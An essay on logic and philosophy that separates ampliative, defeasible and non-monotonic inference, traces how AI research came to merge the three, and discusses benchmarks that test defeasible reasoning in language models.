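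We can get the same relation by permanently excluding every possible world in which Tweety is a flightless bird. A conclusion then follows if it is true in all the remaining worlds where the premises are true. Preferential models also exclude worlds, but they are non-monotonic because which worlds they exclude depends on the premises.

### Why the subject matter makes a difference

Classical consequence is closed under uniform substitution, which means that a valid argument stays valid when we replace a simple sentence throughout with any other sentence. Pivotal-assumption consequence usually lacks this property. For example, if we replace "Tweety flies" with "Tweety speaks French", the conclusion no longer follows from "Tweety is a bird", because K contains nothing that links being a bird to speaking French.

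A cleverer choice of K wouldn't help. Hosni (2005), in *A note on Bridges from Classical to Nonmonotonic Logic*, draws attention to a theorem in Makinson's book about supraclassical relations, which allow everything classical logic allows and possibly more. If such a relation is monotonic and meets Tarski's two conditions, it is closed under substitution in only two cases. Either it is classical consequence itself, or every sentence follows from everything. The proof is short:

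1. Suppose the relation allows a step from A to B that classical logic doesn't. Then in some possible world A is true and B is false.
2. Replace each simple sentence that is true in that world with "it is raining or it isn't", and each one that is false with "it is raining and it isn't".
3. A has now become a logical truth and B a contradiction. If the relation is closed under substitution, the contradiction follows from the logical truth.
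4. Any premises classically entail the logical truth, and the contradiction classically entails every sentence. So every sentence follows from any premises.

A useful monotonic relation that goes beyond classical logic must therefore depend on what the sentences are about. Someone who thinks that logic concerns only form will say that such a relation isn't a logic. Hosni answers that we have to suspend our habit of expecting closure under substitution, and adds that most of the interesting non-monotonic relations built from these bridges lack it too.

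"Ampliative" and "supraclassical" have different meanings. Classical consequence is supraclassical, since it allows every classical inference, but none of its inferences are ampliative. Morgan's relation about the cat and the dog allows many ampliative inferences, but it isn't supraclassical because its premises don't follow from themselves. Even "supraclassical and not classical" isn't equivalent to "ampliative", because it describes a whole relation rather than a single inference. Most of the inferences that a supraclassical relation allows may be ordinary deductions.

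Nor does "supraclassical" mean "non-monotonic", since every relation with a fixed K is both supraclassical and monotonic.

### Letting the assumptions give way

To make pivotal-assumption consequence non-monotonic, we drop assumptions from K when the premises contradict it. We find the maximal subsets of K that are consistent with the premises, and accept a conclusion if, for every such subset, it follows from the premises and that subset. This is Rescher and Manor's method for inconsistent premises, except that only the background assumptions can be dropped.

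Suppose K contains two assumptions:

- If Tweety is a bird, it flies.
- If Tweety is a bird, it has wings.

Suppose we assume that birds fly and that birds have wings. The premise "Tweety is a bird" is consistent with both assumptions, so we conclude that Tweety flies and has wings. If we add the premise "Tweety does not fly", the only maximal subset of the assumptions consistent with the premises contains just the assumption about wings. We still conclude that Tweety has wings, but no longer that it flies.

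The closed-world assumption also takes this form if K contains the denial of every simple positive statement. The method even works when the register records only that Ann or Bob has the spare key. One maximal subset contains "Ann doesn't have it" and the other contains "Bob doesn't have it", so we conclude that exactly one of them has the key. Reiter's version produced a contradiction in this case.

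However, the results depend on how we word the assumptions. "If Tweety is a bird, it flies and has wings" is equivalent to the two assumptions above. But if K contains only this sentence, learning that Tweety is a flightless bird forces us to discard all of it, and we can't conclude that Tweety has wings.

If we try to remove this dependence by putting everything that K entails into K, we can lose more conclusions. "If Tweety is a bird, it flies" entails "if Tweety is a bird, it flies or has no wings", so K now contains the second sentence too. If Tweety is a flightless bird, that sentence implies that Tweety has no wings. One maximal subset contains it and another contains the original assumption about wings, so again we can't conclude that Tweety has wings. In general, if K contains everything it entails and the premises contradict it, only the classical consequences of the premises remain.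 Hosni reports that Makinson called this a dilemma.

One solution is to use only some of the maximal subsets. Pięta develops this approach further in *Nonmonotonic variants of pivotal assumptions and tableau methods*. It requires a reason to prefer some subsets to others, such as the ranking by entrenchment in belief revision theory.

### The hidden-premise objection

A critic could deny that any of this is ampliative, because K consists of premises that we left unwritten, and once we write them down, "Tweety flies" is an ordinary deduction. The same objection applies to every other example, since whenever someone infers B from A, we can add the premise "if A, then B" to make the inference a deduction.

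Łukowski (2014), in *Logical problems with nonmonotonicity*, argues that none of the familiar informal examples of non-monotonic reasoning he considered meets the definition. One could defend such a view by again counting background assumptions as premises. The definition compares what follows from a set of premises with what follows from a larger set that contains them. If "birds fly" was a premise all along, someone who drops it on hearing about a penguin has replaced one premise with another, and conclusions can disappear in that case even under a monotonic relation.

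Adding a suitable premise can make any inference deductive, whether it is good or bad. For example, "Tweety is a bird, so the moon is made of cheese" becomes a deduction if we add "if Tweety is a bird, the moon is made of cheese". So we can't tell whether an inference was reasonable, or whether anyone relied on the added premise, just because adding it would make the inference deductive.

The added premise must also contain at least as much new information as the conclusion. If A and K together entail C, every possible world left open by A and K is also left open by A and C, so K adds at least as many bits to A as C does. In the ten-swan example, with equal weight for every arrangement of colors, inferring from nine white swans that the tenth is white adds one bit. The premise "all ten swans are the same color" would make this inference a deduction, but it also adds one bit to what you have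 seen. It would have added nine bits before you saw any swans. The critic has moved the new information from the conclusion to a premise, which still has to be justified.

Some monotonic relations can't be explained by background premises of this kind at all. Areces, Cassano and Fervari (2022), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning via Dynamic Consequence*, study another of Makinson's bridges, which uses extra rules of inference in place of extra assumptions. Suppose a doctor has two rules:

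- From "the blood test is positive", infer "the patient is infected".
- From "the swab is positive", infer "the patient is infected".

She hears that one of the two tests was positive, but not which one. Neither of her rules applies, so she can't conclude that the patient is infected. But any background assumptions that yielded "infected" from each positive test separately would also yield it from "the blood test or the swab is positive", so they can't reproduce what her rules do. To imitate her rules, the critic would need premises about what she has derived so far, not only about the tests.

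The doctor's relation is still monotonic. Areces and colleagues explain that it becomes non-monotonic only if we add a consistency check, which stops her from applying a rule if she has already derived the opposite of its conclusion. Trying every order of the rules then gives exactly the conclusions a credulous reasoner accepts in Reiter's default logic with normal defaults.

### Inductive bias

In his textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), Tom Mitchell used the idea of hidden premises to define a learning program's inductive bias. The bias is a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training data and a description of each new case, deductively entails the program's predictions.

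Suppose a spam filter can detect only whether an email contains a link and whether the sender is known. There are then four kinds of email, and 16 ways to label them as spam or not spam. In the training data, emails from unknown senders are spam if they contain a link and not spam if they don't. Four of the 16 labelings fit the data. Each kind of email missing from the data is spam under two of these labelings and not spam under the other two.

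If we also assume that only one of the two features matters, a single labeling remains, in which an email is spam if and only if it contains a link. The filter can then classify emails from known senders, and its predictions follow deductively from the data and the assumption.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalize the first half of this example. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) describes them as stating that all learners are equally accurate on average if every learning problem has equal weight. In the example, each unseen kind of email is spam in exactly half of the labelings that fit the data, so any prediction about it is right in half of them. The swan example gave the same result when all arrangements of colors had equal weight.

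This leads to a puzzle, which Sterkenburg (2021) illustrates in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* by comparing two methods. One picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, and the other picks the rule that makes the most. The theorems suggest that the two methods are equally good, yet researchers can prove that the first is good and can't prove this about the second.

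Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, answer that the theorems treat a learner as taking in only data. Such a learner must have its bias built in, and that bias needs a justification. But many standard methods also require a model for each application, such as a list of candidate rules that the user chooses. The bias is then in the list, and we can justify the method relative to it. If the list isn't too varied, and future emails come from the same source as the training emails, then with enough data the best-fitting rule will probably be nearly as good as the best rule on the list, while the worst-fitting rule has no similar guarantee.

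Whether the filter goes beyond its premises therefore depends on whether we count only the data as premises, or also the assumption that the list contains the right rule. Mitchell's definition doesn't settle this, because it doesn't require a program to store or use the assumptions. If a program always makes the same predictions from the same data, an observer can find assumptions that entail those predictions, if only by listing what the program would predict in each case. The predictions then match a deduction, though the program may have reached them another way.

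Goldblum and colleagues object to giving all problems equal weight because nearly all the resulting data sets would be highly complex, whereas real problems tend to produce simpler data. Of all possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, for example, fewer than one in a thousand can be generated by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the list, because there are too few short programs. A learner that favors simple patterns would do badly on most of these lists but can do well on real problems. This is a good reason to reject the skeptical conclusion in practice. But our evidence that real problems are simple comes from problems we have already seen, so we go beyond that evidence when we assume that the next one will be simple too.

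### Prior probabilities as premises

Colin Howson made a similar claim about probability. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), he agrees with David Hume that no sound reasoning leads from observations alone to conclusions about what we haven't observed. He credits Hume with discovering that a sound inductive inference also needs an assumption that gives some of the possibilities left open by the evidence more weight than others. In Bayesian reasoning, prior probabilities do this. Howson counts them as premises and concludes that Bayesian inference is non-ampliative.

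Howson says that "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out". For example, given nine white swans, Carnap's weighting entails a probability of 10/11 that the tenth is white, while giving every arrangement of colours equal weight entails 1/2. The laws of probability permit either weighting, so neither conclusion follows from those laws and the nine swans alone.

His claim covers only conclusions about probabilities. Someone who accepts that the tenth swan is white, as Kyburg's engineer accepts a measurement, goes beyond both the evidence and the prior. Hosni similarly calls non-monotonic logics deductive because the reasoning about them is classical. We can prove that "Tweety flies" follows by default from "Tweety is a bird", but the proof doesn't show that Tweety flies.

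Even the new probability requires one more premise. The usual updating rule, conditionalization, says that after learning A, your probability for B should equal your old probability for B given A. Howson denies that this rule always holds, and compares it with a faulty rule for ordinary beliefs, which says that if you accept "if A, then B" and later learn A, you should accept B. Suppose you are sure that your lamp works, and therefore accept "if the lamp is broken, it works", reading "if" in the classical way. If you then learn that the lamp is broken, you should give up the conditional rather than conclude that the lamp works. Likewise, the new probability of 10/11 follows only if seeing the nine white swans hasn't changed your probability for a tenth white swan given nine white ones. Howson's deduction needs this conditional probability to stay fixed, just as K stays fixed in pivotal-assumption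 consequence.

De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, develops Howson's remarks into an account in which priors are the premises, conditionalization is the rule of inference and the updated probabilities are the conclusion. Frank Ramsey, Samir Okasha and Marc Lange had objected that such a conclusion is only as well justified as the priors. Howson can reply that deductive logic doesn't justify its premises either. De Canson strengthens this reply with Peirce's view that inquiry has to start from the beliefs we already have, so that only changes of belief need justification.

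De Canson nevertheless thinks the account fails. It needs the rule "if you have these priors, you ought to adopt these new probabilities". A weaker rule only forbids combining the priors with different new probabilities. You can follow the weaker rule by changing either the priors or the new probabilities, so, like the advice to avoid inconsistency, it doesn't determine what you should conclude. De Canson argues that we can't justify the stronger rule without also justifying the priors. If so, Howson can't treat the priors as premises and leave their justification to someone else.

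### Facts that license inductions

Chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth, get 271°C, and conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C. If they found that a few samples of wax melted at 91°C, it would be rash to conclude that all wax does. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, uses this pair to argue that no universal rule of induction exists. The two inferences have the same form, but the first is safer because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" names various mixtures.

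Norton holds that every good induction depends on some such fact, which he calls its material postulate. Replacing "bismuth" with "wax" turns a good inference into a bad one, much as replacing "flies" with "speaks French" did under Makinson's relation. On both accounts, reasoning that goes beyond deduction depends on its subject matter.

Norton doesn't usually treat the material postulate as a hidden premise. He says that it justifies the induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it, just as someone can make a valid deduction without knowing which rule she is using. It therefore works more like the doctor's rules than like the assumptions in K. Adding it as a premise wouldn't produce a deduction, because samples of an element are only *generally* alike. A deduction would need the premise that all samples of an element melt at the same temperature, which is false because sulfur has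 several forms with different melting points.

Sometimes the background facts are strong enough to make an inference deductive. Newton considered forces that weaken with distance r from the sun as 1/rⁿ. He proved that for a nearly circular orbit, the angle between a planet's nearest and farthest points is 180°/√(3 − n). If the angle isn't 180°, those points gradually move around the sun. Astronomers observed that they didn't, so n had to be 2. This conclusion follows deductively from the observation, given Newton's mechanics and the assumption that the force has this form. Norton argues that scientists had already taken the inductive risk when they accepted the background theory.

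Norton argues that we learn that samples of an element are alike through further inductions, which depend on further facts. He argues that this regress is neither infinite nor demonstrably harmful, and that it may end in plain facts of experience. If it does, some step from those facts to a general claim must have gone beyond them. A critic who turns each such step into a deduction by adding a general premise must eventually accept one of these premises without support.

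### What counts as a premise

Howson and Norton agree that observations support a prediction only when something else is added. Howson adds it to the premises and keeps a universal logic of consistency, so he calls the inference non-ampliative. Norton adds it to the logic, and in a later chapter, *Why Not Bayes*, holds that any logic of induction must go beyond logical consistency. He can therefore call the inference ampliative, even if both accept the same facts about bismuth.

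The Tweety inference allows the same choice. Its labels depend on how we treat "if Tweety is a bird, it flies":

| Treatment of the assumption | Is "Tweety flies" ampliative? | Result of adding "Tweety does not fly" |
|---|---|---|
| A listed premise | No | Contradiction |
| A fixed background assumption | Yes | Contradiction |
| A background assumption that gives way | Yes | The conclusion disappears, so the relation is non-monotonic |
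| A listed premise that the reasoner then drops | No | The conclusion disappears, but the relation can be monotonic |

The choice of which assumptions to list as premises isn't completely free. We have a reason to list an assumption if a person states it or would cite it when challenged. We have the same reason to list a model that a program takes as an input. We have much less reason to list an assumption that an observer worked out afterwards from the program's predictions.

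Listing an assumption is also useful in practice, even though it doesn't make the conclusion any safer. Norton points out that it is hard to judge how reliable "some are, so all are" is in general, but scientists can investigate whether samples of a particular element melt at the same temperature.

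## Why computational work treats the three distinctions as one

In the early 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence argued about whether programs should represent knowledge in formal logic. McCarthy thought they should, but Minsky disagreed and gave his reasons in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974). One reason, under the heading "Monotonicity", was that new axioms can only add theorems to a logical system, so "none can disappear". The habit of treating the three distinctions as one grew out of attempts to answer this objection.

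### Minsky's complaint

Minsky wanted programs to follow advice such as "don't cross the road if a car is coming". A program usually can't prove that no car is coming. But in Planner, a programming language Carl Hewitt developed at MIT, it can try to prove that a car is coming and cross if the attempt fails. The conclusion that the road is clear goes beyond what the program has observed, and the program must withdraw it if it detects a car. So far this resembles the Tweety example.

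In Minsky's example of nearness, by contrast, a program has the axiom that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. On a long street where each house is near the next, the axiom entails that the first house is near the last. Minsky wanted to be able to add an instruction to stop after about three uses of the axiom. Adding it would remove conclusions, so the system would be non-monotonic. But the program would conclude only some of what its axioms entail, so none of its conclusions would be ampliative.

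The original complaint was therefore that programs sometimes need to draw more conclusions than classical logic allows, and sometimes fewer. Most later work concentrated on the first need.

### The logics of 1980

Programmers had already built tools for drawing conclusions from missing information. Sandewall (2006) recalls several in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. In 1967 he added an operator called "unless" to a programming system to deal with exceptional circumstances that one can usually ignore, such as the ceiling falling down. Planner had an instruction that succeeded whenever an attempt to prove something failed, and the programming language Prolog gained a similar one in 1972.

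It wasn't clear that these tools had a logic. In 1975 Ivan Kramosil argued that nobody could give such systems a meaningful semantics. Three answers appeared in a 1980 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*: McCarthy's circumscription, Reiter's default logic, and a logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Reiter had already proposed in 1978 that the idea of a default could unify "unless", the Planner instruction, the Prolog rule and the default settings in ordinary software.

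The abstract of McDermott and Doyle's *Non-Monotonic Logic I* defines non-monotonic logics as those in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems. McDermott and Doyle then say that such logics are important for modeling the beliefs of programs that make predictions from incomplete information and later revise them. The definition is about a logic, but the programs reason ampliatively, because their predictions go beyond their information, and defeasibly, because they may have to retract those predictions. They don't say that these three ideas are the same, but a reader who learns the word "non-monotonic" from this abstract learns all three at once.

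These logics also lost an earlier way of marking conclusions as tentative. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed a rule that lets a reasoner write "probably p" if p is normally the case and is consistent with the earlier lines of a proof. Two years later Sandewall proposed a simpler rule, which lets a program conclude C if it has proved A and can't prove B. As Sandewall points out, the simpler rule no longer distinguishes hard conclusions from those obtained by default. A program that uses it stores "Tweety flies" in the same form whether it proved this or presumed it.

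The distinction turned out to be useful. In the late 1980s, road-traffic experts on a European research project reported that many accidents happen because a driver makes a plausible but wrong guess about a situation. To describe such an accident, a program has to represent that something is normally true but was false this time.

### Pollock's translation

Philosophers were studying defeasible reasoning during the same years, but Sandewall reports that the two fields had no contact early on. Pollock, a philosopher, says the same. He believed he had worked out the first formal semantics for defeasible reasoning in 1979, but he didn't publish it at the time because he knew nothing about artificial intelligence and assumed nobody would be interested.

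In 1987 Pollock wrote that what philosophers call defeasible reasoning is roughly the same as what researchers in artificial intelligence call non-monotonic reasoning. Each group could learn from this that the other had been working on its problem. He had reasons to say "roughly". He later wrote that the computer scientists had rediscovered the concept under another label, and that their theories were "mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve" because they couldn't accommodate all the kinds of defeasible reasoning that people use. In *Justification and Defeat* he contrasted his approach with default logic and circumscription by emphasizing that his subject was reasoning.

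Later writers usually kept the equation and dropped the "roughly", but disagreed about how the terms were related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats defeasible reasoning as the subject and non-monotonic logic as the tool for studying it. It says people often take the two fields to be coextensive because *most* logics for defeasible reasoning violate monotonicity. An earlier version of the entry called everyday inferences themselves non-monotonic. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* treats defeasible reasoning as one of several approaches within non-monotonic reasoning. *DERELAB* describes testing defeasibility as a "more nuanced way" of testing non-monotonic reasoning, and *ArgGYM* (2026), another test for language models, joins the two terms to name a single field.

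"Ampliative" came to be grouped with the other two terms in the same way. *Evaluating Defaults* contains the phrase "ampliative (inductive, nonmonotonic) argument". Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, contrasts defeasible reasoning with demonstrations whose conclusions follow necessarily, so "defeasible" comes close to meaning "not deductive".

A short passage by Sacco and colleagues combines all three ideas. They define defeasible reasoning as reasoning that doesn't preserve truth in all circumstances, which is nearly the definition of "ampliative". They then explain "non-monotonic" as meaning both that new knowledge can force a retraction and that a conclusion can fail in some possible situations, and they treat these explanations as equivalent. But the two differ. Your conclusion that you have no older brother holds in every circumstance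 where your premises are true, yet a new premise can still force you to retract it.

### Two classifications combined into one

*Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explicitly merges two classifications of inference. One divides inferences into deductive, inductive and abductive, and the other divides them into monotonic and defeasible. The survey combines these into a single division between deductive and defeasible inference.

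They reason that a deductive conclusion must be true if the premises are, so later knowledge can't affect its validity. A non-deductive conclusion may be wrong, so later knowledge may lead the reasoner to retract it. This is essentially the argument that all three distinctions depend only on whether the premises entail the conclusion, and it has the same gaps. Their second division also makes "monotonic" the opposite of "defeasible", although "monotonic" describes a consequence relation and "defeasible" describes a conclusion. This leaves no place for a defeasible conclusion under a monotonic relation.

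Yu and colleagues add further differences between the two sides:

| | Deductive inference | Defeasible inference |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | Probably true |
| How knowledge bears on it | Supports it | Strengthens, weakens or rebuts it |
| Quality | Valid or invalid | Weak to strong |
| Knowledge required | Bounded | Unbounded |

The last row describes a real practical difference. Someone who has found enough premises for a proof can stop looking, while someone who reasons by default might always benefit from knowing more. But this holds only if the premises are consistent. The detective who infers from "Ann was in the kitchen and the kettle was on" that the kettle was on is making a deduction, yet she should still check the rest of her file for contradictions before relying on it. The second row leaves no separate place for undercutting. The red lamp isn't evidence against the vase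 being red, so this scheme can only represent it as something that weakens the conclusion.

Their example of induction also depends on an ambiguity. Someone infers "birds can fly" from "parrots can fly" and "eagles can fly", then learns that ostriches can't and retracts the conclusion. She has to retract it if it meant that all birds can fly, but not if it meant that birds usually can, because that allows exceptions.

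Yu and colleagues also write that natural language allows defeasible reasoning "where formal language fails". Read literally, this denies that formal languages for defeasible reasoning exist, but Reiter, McCarthy, and McDermott and Doyle had published such languages 43 years earlier, and the field took its vocabulary from them. Yu and colleagues may have meant that these systems never coped with the open-ended knowledge of everyday life, which was one of Minsky's objections to logic.

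### Three spectra, two patterns

Salimi and colleagues come closer to keeping the distinctions apart. Their April 2026 survey of abductive reasoning in language models describes three spectra, which concern the permanence of a conclusion, the formal effect of adding premises, and the information an inference yields. They note that computational writers often use the terms interchangeably.

They then call defeasibility and non-monotonicity "practically two sides of the same coin". On their account, defeasibility is the conceptual property and non-monotonicity is the formal mechanism that permits it. But retraction doesn't require a non-monotonic logic, since Sarah could retract her conclusions about the mall by changing her assumptions within a monotonic one.

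Their table, with rows and columns exchanged, classifies the three kinds of inference like this:

| | Defeasible? | Monotonic? | Ampliative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No | Yes | No |
| Induction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abduction | Yes | No | Yes |

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight patterns of answers, and only two appear here. Anyone who knew one column could fill in the others.

In the row for deduction, "monotonic" correctly describes classical consequence as a whole, but not every relation that contains deductive steps. The detective's deduction about the kettle belongs both to classical consequence, which is monotonic, and to inevitable consequence, which isn't.

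It is disputed whether valid deduction can be defeasible, since Christensen's drugged volunteer arguably loses her support for a conclusion she validly deduced. Deduction is clearly not ampliative if that means that the premises entail the conclusion. But Salimi and colleagues describe ampliative reasoning as producing "intrinsically new insights", and by that standard a surprising proof might be ampliative too.

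### Checking every egg in the box

Suppose someone checks each egg in a box of twelve, finds none cracked, and concludes that no egg in the box is cracked. Logicians traditionally call this complete or perfect induction. The twelve observations, together with the premise that these are all the eggs in the box, entail the conclusion. The inference isn't ampliative, it isn't defeasible relative to those premises, and it belongs to classical consequence, which is monotonic. These answers are the opposite of those in the table in every column.

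One could reply that the egg example isn't really induction. Yu and colleagues define induction as inferring a probable general rule by extrapolating from what is given, and Pollock defines it as generalizing from a restricted sample to an unrestricted conclusion, and neither of these definitions covers it. This reply keeps the table correct, but calling induction "ampliative" then adds no information, because the definition already excludes any generalization that the premises entail.

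Ordinary induction also becomes complete enumeration when the sample grows to include every case. If each combination of cracked and uncracked eggs has equal weight, the conclusion that all twelve are uncracked adds eleven bits of information after she has checked one egg, six after she has checked six, and none after she has checked them all. The inference has the same general form throughout, but it stops being ampliative once she has checked the twelfth egg.

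If a cracked thirteenth egg turns up under the cardboard, the discovery refutes her premise that there are no other eggs, rather than defeating her conclusion. But if her premise was only that she saw no other eggs, it remains true, and her conclusion was both ampliative and defeasible.

Even induction that extrapolates can be monotonic. A chemist who assumes that all samples of an element melt at the same temperature can measure the melting point of one sample of bismuth and draw a conclusion about all bismuth. The conclusion goes beyond her measurement, but adding premises never removes the conclusion as long as her background assumption stays fixed.

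### Explaining a wet street

Computer scientists often state abduction as a formal task. Given a background theory T and an observation O, find a hypothesis H that meets two conditions:

- T and H together entail O.
- T and H are consistent with each other.

Several of the datasets that Salimi and colleagues survey are close to this. In these, a model has to supply a missing fact that would make some statement derivable from given rules.

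Suppose T contains two rules, "if it rained, the street is wet" and "if the street cleaners came, the street is wet". The observation is that the street is wet. T alone doesn't entail this, but T together with "it rained" does, and the two are consistent. Rain is therefore a solution, and so is street cleaning.

If we add "it did not rain" to T, "it rained" contradicts the enlarged theory and is no longer a solution, though street cleaning still is. "It rained" fails only the consistency condition. It still meets the entailment condition, because T and "it rained" together entail that the street is wet, whatever else we add to T.

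What the reasoner loses depends on what she concluded. If she concluded that it rained, she has to withdraw that conclusion. It was ampliative, since the cleaners might have come instead, and defeasible, since both rules and the observation are still true. The table describes this case.

But the formal task alone doesn't support the conclusion that it rained, because street cleaning is an equally good solution. To choose rain, she has to judge that it is the better explanation. Salimi and colleagues divide abduction into two stages, generating hypotheses and selecting among them. A program that only generates hypotheses makes the weaker claim that rain would explain the wet street given T. Whether rain meets the two conditions is a question of logic, so this claim adds nothing to what T and the observation settle.

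Adding "it did not rain" still removes rain from the program's list. The earlier report wasn't wrong, because it was about the smaller theory, just as "I know of no older brother" was about what you knew before you spoke to your aunt. Hypothesis generation in this sense is therefore non-monotonic without being ampliative or defeasible. Salimi and colleagues call the generated set of candidates ampliative, which fits if they mean the ideas are new to the reasoner, but listing a hypothesis doesn't amount to concluding that it is true.

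A cautious reasoner could instead accept what all the available solutions have in common, "it rained or the cleaners came". This goes beyond T, which doesn't rule out other causes. If she learns that it didn't rain, she can keep this disjunction and infer that the cleaners came. She would have to give up the disjunction if someone added the rule "if a water main burst, the street is wet", because she would then have a third solution.

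Peirce's own version of abduction has a weaker conclusion. Someone notices a surprising fact and sees that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true. She concludes only that there is "reason to suspect" that the hypothesis is true. Whether she loses this conclusion on learning that it didn't rain depends on what counts as a reason to suspect something.

A reason can still exist when something outweighs it. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of nights and the street is wet on 40 per cent of mornings. Rain always wets the street, so seeing a wet street raises the probability of rain from .2 to .2/.4, or .5. If you then learn that it didn't rain, the probability falls to 0, but the wet street, taken alone, still raises the probability of rain. On this reading, Peirce's conclusion still holds after you learn more, as "presumably Tweety flies" does in Nutter's logic.

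If "reason to suspect" instead means that it is appropriate to suspect rain now, the conclusion no longer follows once we learn that it didn't rain, since nobody should suspect something she knows to be false. Peirce also wrote that abduction merely suggests that something *may* be. This fits the second reading better, because someone who knows that it didn't rain can't say that it may have rained.

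Learning that the cleaners came, however, makes the wet street unsurprising, so Peirce's first premise no longer describes the reasoner's situation. It may have rained as well, but his schema gives her no new reason to suspect it.

According to Salimi and colleagues, the predominant interpretation of Peirce limits abduction to coming up with hypotheses. The answers in their table fit the later step of accepting a hypothesis, and a single row for abduction can't be right for both steps.

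### How the merging came about

The standard examples partly explain why computational work treats the three distinctions as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces defeasible reasoning with Tweety, the wet street, and the inference from "most As are Bs" to a conclusion about a particular A. It classes all three as ampliative, and a reader can see that some new premise would remove each conclusion. Someone who knows only these examples has no reason to separate the terms. But other examples were available early. Minsky had described the problem of nearness in 1974, Reiter had published his work on databases by 1977, and Moore had accused McDermott and Doyle of confusing two kinds of non-monotonic reasoning. The standard examples don't explain why these other cases had so little effect on the vocabulary.

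Terminology is also part of the explanation. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* notes that researchers in artificial intelligence have usually studied default reasoning under the name "non-monotonic reasoning". That name comes from a formal property of the logics they used as tools. When a field names its subject after a property of its tools, people readily assume that the property is what makes the subject distinctive. The paper uses "default reasoning" instead, to avoid committing itself to any formal architecture. In *Reasoned Assumptions and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1994) objected to a related habit, that of formulating problems about non-monotonic reasoning as problems about nondeductive operations on beliefs. He blamed the undue influence of logical epistemology. His own abstract, however, had introduced non-monotonic logics as models of belief.

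The distinctions also merged because two groups had developed separate literatures, with different vocabularies for overlapping problems. When the groups met, they needed a translation, which Pollock supplied, more than a list of differences. More than thirty years later, Hunter wrote that everyone regarded argumentation and non-monotonic reasoning as closely related but that somebody still needed to clarify the relationship.

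This explains the link between "defeasible" and "non-monotonic" better than it explains their link to "ampliative", which came from a third literature, on induction and the philosophy of science. Kyburg connected that literature with the new logics by arguing that the inferences that interest people in artificial intelligence don't preserve truth, so "we have to be able to back up" when we add premises. A reasoner who wants to stay consistent does have to be able to back up, but the rule she uses need not allow it, as the chemist's fixed assumption shows. Yu and colleagues made the same inference decades later, which suggests that people still merge the distinctions partly because a plausible argument supports doing so, and not only because of the names.

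### Does the merging matter to people who build systems?

There is a good case that computational work does not treat the three distinctions as one. A program that works with incomplete information needs to draw provisional conclusions, record what they depend on, and withdraw them when those grounds change. Doyle's truth maintenance system did this without classifying the reasons for a withdrawal. Batens found that his adaptive logics could handle corrective and ampliative reasoning with the same technical apparatus.

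Results also carry over from one tradition to another. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) reports that Billington's Defeasible Logic satisfies cut, cautious monotony and the condition that premises follow from themselves, all basic requirements that other researchers had proposed for non-monotonic systems. Later work built an argumentation system on top of Defeasible Logic and showed that it fits Phan Minh Dung's general theory of arguments and attacks. According to *ArgGYM*, Dung had shown how to understand forms of non-monotonic inference in terms of arguments. Salimi and colleagues describe methods for defeasible, non-monotonic and ampliative reasoning as "broadly transferable".

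The case for treating the three distinctions as one is strongest while a program is drawing and withdrawing conclusions, and weaker when somebody has to decide what else to change after a withdrawal. For example, a travel program might find no record of a direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse and conclude that there isn't one. Then someone adds a record showing that an airline has been running one for a year. The database was incomplete, so the program's other negative answers deserve less confidence, especially those about that airline. By contrast, finding out that Tweety is a penguin is no reason to be less confident that other birds fly.

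A program that records both events only as "default conclusion withdrawn" can't respond to them differently. One remedy is to tag each conclusion with the assumptions behind it, as in a system by the computer scientist Johan de Kleer that Kyburg mentions. The travel program could then find and recheck every answer that assumed the airline's records were complete.

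## What tests of defeasible and abductive reasoning in language models measure

Researchers usually test how a language model reasons by putting premises in the prompt, the text given to the model, and asking a question. Many then add a premise and ask again. If the model's first answer is that Tweety flies and its second is that Tweety doesn't, it has dropped a conclusion after gaining a premise. Its reasoning is therefore non-monotonic, but that alone doesn't show that it reasons well.

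### Answers that change for the right reasons

Let's say that a conclusion follows from some sentences, for a given model, if the model accepts it when the prompt contains those sentences. This relation is non-monotonic if the model stops accepting even one conclusion when more sentences are added to the prompt. A program that answers "yes" to short prompts and "no" to long ones also meets this condition, although its relation is as useless as the one in Morgan's example about the cat and the dog.

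Some models' answers don't define a consequence relation, because they depend on the order of the premises. A consequence relation pairs conclusions with sets of premises, and a set has no order. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) shuffled the rules in their prompts without changing the correct answers. The three open-weight models they tested were sensitive to the order in more than half of the shuffles.

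A useful test needs some new information that should change the model's answer and some that shouldn't. *ArgGYM* describes two tests. In one, published by Rudinger and colleagues in 2020, models judged whether extra evidence strengthened or weakened an inference. The other, Belief-R, from 2024, tested whether models revised earlier conclusions when given new evidence.

In *DERELAB*, from August 2026, each conversation begins with some general rules and facts about invented kinds of thing, such as "Kitylu". The model then gets one new fact per turn and has to say whether a hypothesis follows ("yes", "no" or "unknown"). Each new fact may support the hypothesis, defeat it or have no bearing on it. Suppose mips and taks are two kinds of zorn, and zorns normally glow. Learning that taks don't glow shouldn't change the conclusion that a particular mip glows. A fixed procedure computes the right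 answer at every turn.

The researchers tested nine models on 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions. When an update concerned a branch of a family tree like the one above that did not affect the answer, Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, still changed its answer 36 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

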